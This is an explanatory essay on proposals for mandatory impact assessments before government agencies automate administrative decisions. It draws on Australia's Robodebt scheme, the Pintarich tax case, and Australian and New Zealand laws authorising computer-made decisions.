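# Mandatory impact assessment before public bodies automate administrative decisions

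## Administrative decisions, automation and the proposal to assess systems first

Mandatory impact assessment legally requires a public body to examine a computer system before using it to decide people's cases. The body considers whether the system would be lawful, what could go wrong and what safeguards surround it, while there is still time to change the design or abandon the project. The Australian Human Rights Commission made the clearest statement of the proposal in its 2021 final report on human rights and technology, which recommended that the federal government legislate for such a duty. By then, an automated program known as Robodebt had sent wrong debt notices to large numbers of Australian welfare recipients.

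The proposal takes most of its vocabulary from administrative law, which controls how government uses its powers over individuals. In administrative law, "decision" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The Commission also uses "AI" in a much broader sense than people ordinarily do.

### Decisions and the power to make them

An administrative decision is a decision that government, or someone acting for it, makes under a legal power and that affects a particular person's rights or interests. Examples are granting a pension or refusing a licence. A minister's choice to introduce a bill or adopt a policy is generally not an administrative decision, although it may affect far more people.

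Officials can make such decisions only if they have the power to do so, which usually comes from a statute. The Commission gives the example of a taxpayer who wants more time to pay a tax debt. Legislation may empower the Deputy Commissioner of Taxation to grant or refuse the extension, and to delegate that power to certain office holders in the tax office. It may also entitle the taxpayer to a hearing first. An officer outside the delegation has no authority to grant the extension, even if granting it would be sensible.

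Statutes of this kind rarely mention technology. Some Australian Acts now allow "computer programs" to make certain decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, has advised that the authority for a computer's decision is certain only if a specific provision grants it.

Powers also differ in how much they leave to the official's judgement. When a statute fixes a payment by formula, the official has nothing to choose. The tax extension involves discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes, which drafters usually mark with "may" rather than "must". An evaluative judgement is a finding that requires weighing, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts, even if the official then has no choice of outcome. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for agencies that want new legislation drafted,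 groups discretions and evaluative findings as exercises of judgement and separates them from decisions on objective criteria.

Australian courts have also restricted what counts as a decision. Under the main federal statute on judicial review, a decision must be "final or operative and determinative", as the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) explains. A conclusion that an official reaches on the way to the outcome does not normally count. Suppose a program works out a person's past income and an officer then issues a debt notice for the difference. Strictly, only the notice is a decision, even though the program's calculation determined the debt. The department acknowledged the difficulty and raised the possibility of a wider framework covering "administrative action", which includes exercising a power to investigate or hold a hearing.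 It was concerned about the cost, since some of those actions have no direct effect on anyone's rights. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, preferred the wider framework. In his submission to the department, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), he pointed out that an agency which misjudged whether an action affected rights could end up avoiding the safeguards altogether.

### Rules, learning and degrees of automation

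Automated decision-making means using a computer system to make all or part of an administrative decision. It predates the current interest in artificial intelligence and does not depend on it. Most of the Australian government's systems are rules-based, meaning they apply instructions that people wrote in advance. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment for applicants over 18. The program reads the applicant's age from identity documents and approves the payment if the applicant is old enough.

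A machine-learning system instead gets its rules by finding patterns in past data. The department's example is a payment available only for a "charitable purpose". Developers could train a system on earlier applications and officials' decisions on them, and the system would then infer whether a new application passes the test. Such a system can handle more factors and messier facts than a list of instructions can. It can also reproduce the biases in the old decisions, and its programmers may be unable to explain why it produced a given result.

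Rules-based systems can be large. In *Automated assistance to administrative decision-making*, a speech he gave as Ombudsman, McMillan (2007) described the claims system at the Department of Veterans' Affairs, which led staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and over 9,700 rules. The department estimated that 30% fewer officers were deciding 30% more claims in 60% less time. Errors in so many rules can be hard to find, and they repeat in every case to which the faulty rule applies.

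In full automation, no person is involved between the input and the outcome. Partial automation covers everything short of that. A program may retrieve records from a database, without analysing them, for an officer to read. It may analyse the records and prompt the officer with points to consider. Or it may recommend an outcome, which the officer signs with little or no analysis of the data. The Attorney-General's Department lists all three as processes in which a human remains involved. The third is very close to full automation in practice, and Anderson warned that officers who are supposed to decide independently may simply be signing off on the computer's answer.

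### What makes a decision "AI-informed"

The Australian Human Rights Commission built its proposal around the term "AI-informed decision making", which covers any decision or decision-making process that is materially assisted by an AI technology or technique and has a legal, or similarly significant, effect for an individual.

The Commission included the process as well as the outcome because either can infringe a person's rights. An outcome does so when someone is refused a loan because of their sex. Giving weight to race in a tool that predicts reoffending is a wrong in the process, whatever score a defendant receives.

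The wording about effects comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The Commission relied on the British data protection regulator's reading, under which a legal effect is one that affects a person's legal status or rights, such as access to a social security benefit. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and the regulator gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. This element excludes few administrative decisions, because most of them affect legal rights by their nature.

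Materiality is harder to define, but the Commission gave two examples. The use of AI is generally material when it generates a data point that a human decision-maker relies on to reach the final decision. For instance, an officer might refuse a taxpayer an extension because software gave the taxpayer a high risk score for default. The use of AI is not material when the officer types the decision in a sophisticated word processor whose makers used AI to develop it, because the program records the decision without affecting it.

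The difference is whether the software contributes to the outcome, which cannot be judged from a product's name. A word processor that drafts the reasons for refusal, or condenses a long file into a page that the officer reads instead, does more than record. Whether it materially assists the decision depends on how the officer uses the page. The Commission conceded that context matters but gave no threshold. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel avoids the problem by leaving materiality out of its definition of automated decision-making. The definition covers any computer system that automates part of the process, and expressly includes summaries, preliminary assessments and commentary on the law. It is easier to apply, but a duty to assess every system it covers would catch many minor tools.

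The Commission declined to propose a statutory definition of AI-informed decision-making, on the ground that the law should regulate decisions and not the technology behind them. Yet it wanted a statute under which the use of an AI-informed system would trigger an assessment, and such a statute needs a definition, whether parliament writes it or the courts develop it case by case. The Commission's usage points to a broad one. It treated AI as a cluster of techniques that includes some forms of automation, and its leading case study in social services was Robodebt, which involved a simple comparison of income records. An agency could therefore hardly avoid the proposed duty by showing that its system does not learn from data.

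### Three kinds of review

A person who objects to an administrative decision may have up to three ways to challenge it, depending on the statute. In internal review, the agency that made the decision reconsiders it, normally using a different officer. In merits review, an independent tribunal can look at the facts and the law afresh and ordinarily substitute a better decision. The Administrative Review Tribunal now does this at federal level in Australia. In judicial review, a court decides only whether the decision was lawful, so a judge who would have granted the taxpayer's extension must still leave a lawful refusal alone.

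Australian tribunals look for the "correct or preferable" decision. In *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, Ng (2021) reports legal scholar Janina Boughey's argument that this standard could cause trouble for automated systems, since tribunal members might not be satisfied that a decision is correct or preferable if they cannot understand how the system reached it. Ng also explains that applicants for judicial review under the main federal statute must show that there was a decision, that it was of an administrative character, and that it was made under an enactment. A merely preparatory computation may not count as a decision.

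All three reviews take place after the decision, and someone generally has to request them, whereas an impact assessment takes place beforehand without the affected person having to request it.

### Recommendation 2

In Recommendation 2 of its 2021 report the Australian Human Rights Commission called for legislation under which any federal department or agency would have to carry out a human rights impact assessment before using an AI-informed system to make administrative decisions. The assessment would ask four questions:

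- Does the system comply with Australia's obligations under international human rights law?
- Will it automate any discretionary element of the decisions, judged by the Ombudsman's guide to automated decision-making and other expert guidance?
- Does it provide for human decision-makers to review decisions appropriately?
- Does legislation authorise and govern it?

Human rights other than privacy are also relevant here, although privacy dominated early debate about AI. For a welfare system, the Commission pointed to the rights to social security, equality and an effective remedy. It cited the United Nations committee that oversees economic and social rights, which holds that eligibility criteria for benefits must be "reasonable, proportionate and transparent", and that a government must have reasonable grounds and follow due process when it withdraws or reduces a benefit.

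A system that breaches human rights obligations, or that has no basis in legislation, has a defect the agency must fix. The question about discretion is only whether the system will automate any, and the recommendation does not state what happens if it will. Nor does the recommendation forbid an agency to go ahead after a bad assessment. That condition appears in the Commission's discussion, where it argued that government should proceed only with "sufficient confidence" that the system would not breach human rights. A parliament could enact the text of Recommendation 2 faithfully without including that condition, and agencies would then have to ask the questions but not act on the answers.

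The assessment must also include public consultation, especially with the people whom the system is most likely to affect. Several submitters to the Commission cited Robodebt as proof that consultation is needed, and wanted agencies to hear from the staff who would operate a system as well as from vulnerable members of the public. A smaller number thought consultation impractical or unnecessary because of the cost and delay, but the Commission agreed with the majority.

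As worded, the recommendation applies to departments and agencies. But the Commission wanted an assessment for AI in all administrative decisions "made by or on behalf of government", because government business enterprises and private organisations increasingly make such decisions too. Without this wider scope, an agency could avoid the duty by hiring a contractor to make the decisions.

The Commission had also asked in its consultation how government might establish that AI would produce better decisions, meaning more reliable, efficient or safe ones, than the existing method or some alternative. Some submissions proposed a cost-benefit analysis. Most preferred a human rights assessment as more explicit and targeted, and the Commission agreed, adding little argument of its own. A fair argument for this preference is that a cost-benefit analysis sums gains and losses, so faster payments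 for a million people can outweigh wrongful refusals for a thousand, whereas in a rights assessment the assessors have to consider what happens to the thousand. But the choice left a gap, because none of the four questions directly covers whether the new system would be more accurate than the officials it replaces, or whether the agency needs it at all. Accuracy is covered indirectly, through the Ombudsman's guide, which advises against automation that would compromise it.

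### How the proposal developed

The idea that agencies should check automated systems against legal principles before relying on them goes back at least to 2004, when the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, reported on what were then called expert systems. It surveyed the systems in use, which already helped to set tax rates, welfare payments and veterans' pensions, and drew up 27 best-practice principles from five values: lawfulness, fairness, rationality, transparency and efficiency. In 2007 a working group of agencies turned these into a practical guide, with what McMillan described as a checklist of 120 questions for people designing a system. The guide has always been advisory. The Australian Human Rights Commission had the 2019 edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, before it in 2021 when it proposed making assessment a statutory duty.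 The current edition, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), advises agencies to carry out a risk assessment and a privacy impact assessment. In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department, responding to the royal commission into Robodebt, opened a consultation on a general framework for automated decisions. In response to the consultation, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2025) urges the government to implement Recommendations 2 to 8 of the 2021 report, which also deal with notice and reasons, and again asks for mandatory human rights assessments before agencies deploy automated systems.

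The Ombudsman was less supportive of the idea in the same consultation. Anderson agreed that agencies should consider unlawful and unfair effects while designing a system, but wrote that mandating a particular approach to risk assessment "provides no guarantee of meaningful safeguards". He saw assessments as a useful supplement to legislation that makes clear when agencies may and may not automate. By July 2026 the government had assigned the Attorney-General to lead a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Its requirements include a duty to assess risks, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) from the parliamentary tracking service OPAX.

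## The case for assessing a system before it is used

An agency can learn that its computer system makes mistakes before it relies on the system, or it can learn afterwards from the people who received wrong decisions. The argument for making agencies look beforehand has five premises:

- One design error can make thousands of decisions wrong.
- Few of the people affected challenge their decisions.
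- Late correction is costly, and some of the damage is permanent.
- A check before use can find errors of this kind.
- Agencies will not check reliably unless the law makes them.

Supporters usually cite Robodebt as evidence for the whole argument, but it supports the last premise poorly because officials looked into the idea in 2014, learned that it was inaccurate and probably unlawful, and went ahead.

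### How one rule produced wrong debts

Australians who work while on social security benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law ties each fortnight's payment to that fortnight's income. The tax office holds employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, divided the tax office's totals evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. Anyone whose reported income looked too low had to explain the difference. Beach (2026) wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, when he approved a class action settlement, that people who did not explain it owed a debt, and that the government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

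A hypothetical worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging her employer's annual total of $26,000 gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150, and is large enough to absorb the cut, the system calculates that she should have received 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 less in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights it finds a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", according to Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by the judge who became president of the Administrative Review Tribunal. The fee would bring her bill to $6,077.50.

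The same calculation is correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. The method therefore failed people with uneven earnings, who are common among benefit recipients. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the public inquiry into Robodebt, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The department had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but a compliance officer examined the files with the strongest signs of overpayment and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, contrasts about 20,000 manually calculated debts a year with 20,000 a week under the automated scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found the system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews'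 *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Once programmers had coded the rules, the system kept applying them until somebody changed them.

A computer that gets 2% of cases wrong is better than a team of officials that gets 5% wrong, but its mistakes can be harder to notice. Officers tend to make different mistakes in similar cases, so a supervisor who compares files has some chance of noticing. When one rule produces every result, the files are consistent and nothing looks odd. There is therefore a case for assessing a system before it is used even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. A faulty rule is also easier to correct, since programmers can fix it once for everybody, whereas a manager has to retrain every officer. The best time to make that correction is before the first decision.

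Putting an officer back into the process does not necessarily help either. The royal commission thought the removal of the human element from Robodebt was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before any debt calculation that used averaging, but the debts remained unlawful because the fault was in the averaging.

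### Why so few people challenge a decision

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 10% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If 3% of the people affected by those errors seek review and all of them succeed, reviewers correct 300 decisions and the other 9,700 remain wrong.

Robodebt's actual rate seems to have been far lower than 3%. Carney, a law professor who had decided Robodebt cases as a tribunal member, calculated that one in 2,000 of its debts reached external review. At that rate, five of the 10,000 wrong decisions in the example would come before a tribunal. His figure leaves out internal reviews, which nobody has managed to count because the department did not tag Robodebt cases, and people whose debts the department recalculated after they sent in more information.

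A low rate of challenge would matter much less if one successful case settled the question for everyone, and Kyrou argues for reforming review to work that way. He reports that between 2016 and 2022 the first tier of the old Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. But the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish these decisions. In March 2017 Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department had declined to attend the hearing, and its written submissions did not answer two of his legal questions. It then decided that it had no grounds to appeal, and carried on averaging. It appealed none of the other adverse first-tier rulings. In May 2018 one official advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

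Parliament has since changed the system. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend. Its president can send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. The president must also tell ministers about systemic faults. Kyrou believes a tribunal with these powers would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017.

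He may well be right, but by March 2017 the department had been averaging incomes for 20 months. Carney's account of a later error is also mixed. Computers at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, had misapplied the law on earnings that straddle two payment fortnights. In 2024 a senior tribunal panel ruled on the issue, the government suspended recovery of the overpayments, and Kyrou referred the matter to the revived Administrative Review Council, which declined to hold an inquiry. By then the systems had produced at least 100,000 wrong payments. Better review can end an error sooner, but it cannot begin until people have received wrong decisions and at least one of them has objected.

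### What late correction cost

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt ended after the government's own senior lawyer, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that aspects of income averaging did not comply with social security legislation. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful in a test case. In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

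Beach put the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million of this from some 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. Carney, using the royal commission's figures, gives 794,000 debts worth $1.751 billion against 526,000 people. The sums are close, but the two counts of people are clearly based on different definitions.

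Ministers had expected the wider budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Instead, the royal commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at $565 million, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party that campaigned against the scheme. The government paid about $112 million in 2021 to settle the class action. The royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026, after the $565 million estimate, Beach approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including up to $60 million for distributing the money.

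Refunds can take years and cannot repair all the harm an automated system does. The Australian government eventually refunded what it had taken through averaging, but even with digital records, finding the people affected was hard. To identify the tribunal cases alone, staff had to read through debt files looking for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly income. Beach expects the administrator to pay the last individual claims by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. He also referred to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt. The settlement compensates those close to them who developed a psychiatric illness as a result, though he thought no sum could be adequate.

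Governments may also decide that a system has grown too large to repair. Payments under Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit for people of working age, swung sharply when people's paydays did not match the period in which they had earned their wages. Carney reports that the British government refused to change the system despite adverse findings, arguing that rebuilding it would cost too much.

The stronger objection is that assessment delays good systems as well as bad ones. A person entitled to a benefit today is worse off if a program that would have approved it in minutes is held back for six months. But the harm depends on the decision being automated. Delaying automatic approvals keeps eligible people waiting, whereas delaying a debt-collection program does recipients no harm and postpones the government's income. The objection is therefore a good reason to speed up the assessment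 of systems that only grant benefits, but a poor reason to exempt a program that takes money away.

### What a check can find

Before using the invented system that gets 10% of its decisions wrong, officials draw 50 cases at random, work out the correct answers by hand and run the same cases through the system. The chance that the system gets all 50 right is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%, so the test has about a 99.5% chance of showing at least one error.

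Testing a random sample of cases works less well for rarer faults. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an error, and officials would need about 300 cases to raise the chance to 95%. Yet errors at that rate would harm 1,000 people across 100,000 decisions. Testers are more likely to find errors if they choose cases that are likely to break the rule, such as students and casual workers when the rule relies on averaging. They have to know who those people are, which is one practical reason to consult welfare groups and front-line staff.

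The arithmetic also depends on somebody being able to establish the correct answer. Nobody could do so with confidence for the earnings that straddled two fortnights. The tribunal panel and a majority of the Full Federal Court reached different views of the law, and the High Court settled the matter only in 2026. A careful assessment in advance might have reported that the statute was unclear, but it could not have determined whether the system's results were right.

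Robodebt presented no such difficulty, and officials had run the comparison. In 2014 Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that officers had calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the royal commission's report. At that rate, a test of two random cases has a 99.75% chance of including at least one mismatch.

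The department also ran a pilot in May and June 2015, with 1,000 recipients and then 1,600. About 60% did not respond to the department, a much higher proportion than officials had assumed when they costed the scheme. Because the scheme allowed the department to average the income of people who did not respond, most cases could have ended in a debt without the department hearing from the person. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a senior manager decided not to send it.

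The four questions in the Australian Human Rights Commission's Recommendation 2 would have exposed more than one problem with Robodebt. The scheme had no proper basis in legislation. The royal commission also found "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during the online phase (AIhub, *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). An assessment of the right to social security would have had to address the department's practice of leaving recipients to disprove its figures, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. The question about discretion would have added little, since averaging is arithmetic. Consultation would probably have helped a good deal, because Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw firsthand that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt properly and began telling colleagues so in early 2016.

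### Whether officials would have listened

Robodebt's history counts against the premise that agencies need a legal duty to check. In June 2014 a compliance branch at Human Services proposed using income averaging far more widely and wrote that legislation was no barrier, relying on a section that permits averaging only in particular circumstances. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law and policy, disagreed. Its in-house lawyers advised late that year that a debt calculated by smoothing income over the year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 one of its officials advised strongly against the proposal.

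Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging and smoothing from a draft brief for ministers. The final brief, which the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February 2015, still included advice that the proposal needed legislative change. The budget proposal that reached Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March did not mention averaging, and it stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. The committee approved it.

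The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared Morrison, former Human Services head Kathryn Campbell and two others of corrupt conduct. It found that two other officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

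By early 2015 the government already had the legal advice and the 95% figure, which were most of what an impact assessment would have told it. A defender of the proposal can argue that this information had not reached the right people, since Cabinet approved the scheme without seeing the advice and the public knew nothing of it. If the law had made the scheme invalid without a published assessment, officials would have had to state publicly, before raising the first debt, which provision allowed averaging.

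The events of 2017 show how determined officials could have evaded such a duty. When the Ombudsman investigated the scheme and asked about its legal basis, Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice. It later supplied the advice with a new opinion that reached the opposite conclusion, and falsely told the Ombudsman that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and both departments then cited the report in their defence. They could have used a dishonest impact assessment in the same way.

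Publicity alone did not stop the scheme either. At a conference in July 2017, the barrister Peter Hanks argued in detail that it was unlawful. The chief counsel of Human Services received a summary during the speech and passed one to the head of the department that evening, but nothing followed. The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers had also nearly finished a critical report that year, but the royal commission concluded that Campbell decided the department should not receive it.

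Carney doubts that checks before use can do much in welfare administration, and not only because particular officials may be dishonest. Governments keep large savings measures secret until budget night, so consultation can start only after ministers have committed to the savings, when it tends to be a token exercise. He accepts that public hearings by an independent body, like those for a planning application, would probably be an adequate safeguard, but he thinks no government would agree to the cost and delay. He would have agencies launch such programs as trials that they can still change, and would give a regulator enforcement powers.

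His objection is convincing about programs like Robodebt, where ministers want the money and senior officials know it. An agency that wrote its own assessment and kept it on file would very likely have produced one that supported the scheme. But deceit is not the usual cause of bad systems. No one seems to have set out to misapply the law on earnings that straddled two fortnights, and a duty to assess can help an agency that has simply failed to check. If an agency is willing to deceive, the assessment has to go to someone outside it who can demand the underlying advice and stop the program. The evidence on how often assessments have changed agencies' plans comes later.

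A narrower remedy would have addressed more directly the point where Robodebt went wrong. The royal commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs legislative change to be lawful, and that Cabinet ministers receive any legal advice on that question with the proposal. The proposal would also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, had reviewed the advice and agreed with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the changes to the budget process. It thought that these changes, together with new rules on dealing with the Ombudsman, should be enough to prevent the same misconduct. The budget changes would not help with a system that needs no Cabinet approval, or with one that is lawful but inaccurate.

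The royal commission made two recommendations about automation itself. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider legislation for a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under it, people would have a clear path to review, departmental websites would explain in plain language how the automated process works, and agencies would make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its technical aspects, fairness, freedom from bias and usability.

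The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, in full or in principle. It rejected a further proposal, in the royal commission's closing observations, to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. An expert checking a future Robodebt could therefore still be denied the crucial papers. Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 would not require an agency to assess a system before using it, nor would they expressly give the auditing body the power to switch one off.

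## What it means for an automated decision to rest on legislation

Recommendation 2 concerns whether legislation authorises and governs an AI-informed system. An agency has to establish whether a statute gives anyone the power to reach this outcome on these facts, whether a computer may exercise that power, and whether the statute sets safeguards for using a computer, such as a right to have an official review the decision.

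A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment helps people on benefits and pensions with heating costs. Parliament created it, so the power to grant it is clear, and the Ministry of Social Development pays it automatically to more than 900,000 people. Yet officials conceded in the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) that the ministry had clear legislative authority to automate only its treatment of some child support payments. The statutory safeguards for automation also covered only those payments.

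Robodebt had the opposite defect. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department use computer programs for any purpose for which he or she may make decisions under social security law, including calculating debts. But that law did not allow either an official or a computer program to raise a debt based on averaged income alone.

### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

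In November 2014 the Australian tax office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked it to remit, or waive, the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed payment with Pintarich in early December and noted that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, Federal Court of Australia, 2018).

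Pintarich wanted the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money. Celantano entered some details into one of hundreds of templates for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter that Celantano never read. In it the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on the due date. The office then told him that he still owed the rest of the interest, about $318,000 based on the November figures.

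After two refusals, the office remitted a small part of the interest in May 2016. Pintarich asked the court to set that decision aside as ultra vires (beyond power), arguing that the office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again (AUSPUBLAW, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, 2018).

All three appeal judges agreed with Pintarich that the letter naturally meant he would owe nothing more if he paid this sum on time. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against him, holding that a decision to remit interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked authority to remit such a large amount, and he went on treating the request as open. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and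 might make official letters less reliable, but thought the circumstances unusual and unlikely to recur often.

Kerr, the third judge, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had authority over the request and meant to send a letter about it. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates a letter, receives it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking. He thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by proving what its officer had been thinking. Departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, so he wrote that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and he doubted that cases like this one would stay rare.

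The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it saw insufficient prospects of success. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, found the question of whether a decision existed "intellectually engaging" but of practically no help in running a modern tax system.

In Pintarich, a human was supposed to make the decision, and software only produced the letter. It is unclear how the majority's reasoning applies to a fully automated system, where no human reaches a conclusion about the individual case. Taken literally, that reasoning means the system's output is not a decision unless a statute treats it as one. An agency might then withdraw an automatic approval that someone had relied on, and a person the system had refused could argue that nobody had yet decided her application.

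The majority left courts some room to avoid these results. They called their two-part test a general statement that might not apply to every issue. They also put aside earlier cases on whether a "decision" existed under review legislation, because those cases raised a different issue. A court could therefore review an automated refusal without contradicting the majority, but neither the agency nor the applicant could be sure in advance that it would.

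Kerr's approach has a drawback too. If a fault sends 10,000 people letters waiving their debts, each letter will look like a decision to the person who receives it. The agency could still argue that the mistake made the decisions legally invalid and that it was free to decide again, an argument the tax office chose not to use against Pintarich. But the agency would have to show a legal error in the apparent decision, whereas on the majority's approach it need only show that its officer had not made up his mind.

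### Provisions that make a program's output an official's decision

Parliament can remove the doubt by legislating that a program's output counts as an official's decision. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example and said such provisions were still uncommon. They are now a familiar part of federal law. In *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy and access to government information, examined the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions.

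Section 6A of the social security legislation is typical. It permits the use of computer programs and treats a program's decision as the decision of the Secretary, who heads the department, so nobody can object that no mental process took place. Rights of appeal apply as though the Secretary had decided in person. The conditions for the outcome stay the same. If a pension requires ten years' residence and the program approves someone after eight, the approval counts as the Secretary's decision but is wrong.

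Official advice on whether an agency needs such a provision has become firmer. In 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman advised that only a specific provision makes the authority certain, which left open the chance that a court would uphold a decision without one. The Ombudsman's current guide tells agencies to identify the authority both for the decision and for automating it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's March 2026 note states that "express legislative authority is required" where a system makes an administrative decision under legislation. If an agency's planned use of computers will need that authority, it must consult the Attorney-General's Department before instructing the drafters.

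The words "under legislation" are recent. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's November 2025 version applied the rule to any system that makes an administrative decision. The newer wording appears to leave out payment schemes that governments run without an Act authorising them.

The note is guidance that the office says is neither a statement of official policy nor a complete account of the law, so a court would not have to follow it. The rule also doesn't cover systems that only recommend an outcome for an official to approve. An agency could therefore avoid the need for legislation by having an officer approve each outcome, however small the officer's role.

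The office also wants each provision to make the holder of a named position ultimately responsible for the computer's decisions. This is usually the minister or the head of the agency. A departmental secretary responsible for two million automated decisions a year will have read almost none of them. Naming the secretary ensures that somebody has to defend a decision under review, but it does not show that anybody has checked the program.

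Sacher and Santow, who was Human Rights Commissioner when the 2021 report came out, recommended that the government audit all existing provisions for automated decisions (Sacher and Santow, 2025). Their submission, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, said each provision should make clear which decisions it covers, which humans are responsible and what safeguards keep the decisions fair and lawful. Section 6A identifies a responsible person, but it covers every decision under social security law and contains no safeguards of its own.

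The same submission proposed amending the Acts Interpretation Act so that the use of automation would not count against treating an action as a decision. That would help someone challenging an automated refusal. It might not have helped Pintarich, who lost because no official had reached a conclusion, not because of the template.

### Listing the decisions or authorising them all

New Zealand has tried both a narrow and a broad authorisation in quick succession. From 1 July 2023, the Social Security Act allowed the Ministry of Social Development to approve automated systems for a short list of matters. The official notice in the New Zealand Gazette, *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023), listed one approved use, which was counting child support as income when calculating a person's benefit. The ministry had to have and follow a written standard for automated decisions. Cabinet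 soon agreed to extend the list to cover, for example, parts of the reapplications jobseekers make every 26 weeks.

Clause 36 of the New Zealand Parliament's 2026 *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, repealed the requirement that automation concern one of the listed matters. The ministry may approve "an automated electronic system" to make any decision or exercise any power under the provisions that the Act specifies. It may also automate social assistance programmes that have no basis in legislation, the kind of scheme that the Australian drafting rule now seems not to cover.

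Parliament passed the bill at the end of May 2026 under urgency, a procedure that allowed it to skip a select committee and public submissions. The bill received royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament's record. The wider power to automate took effect on 1 July, and changes to medical evidence followed on 30 November.

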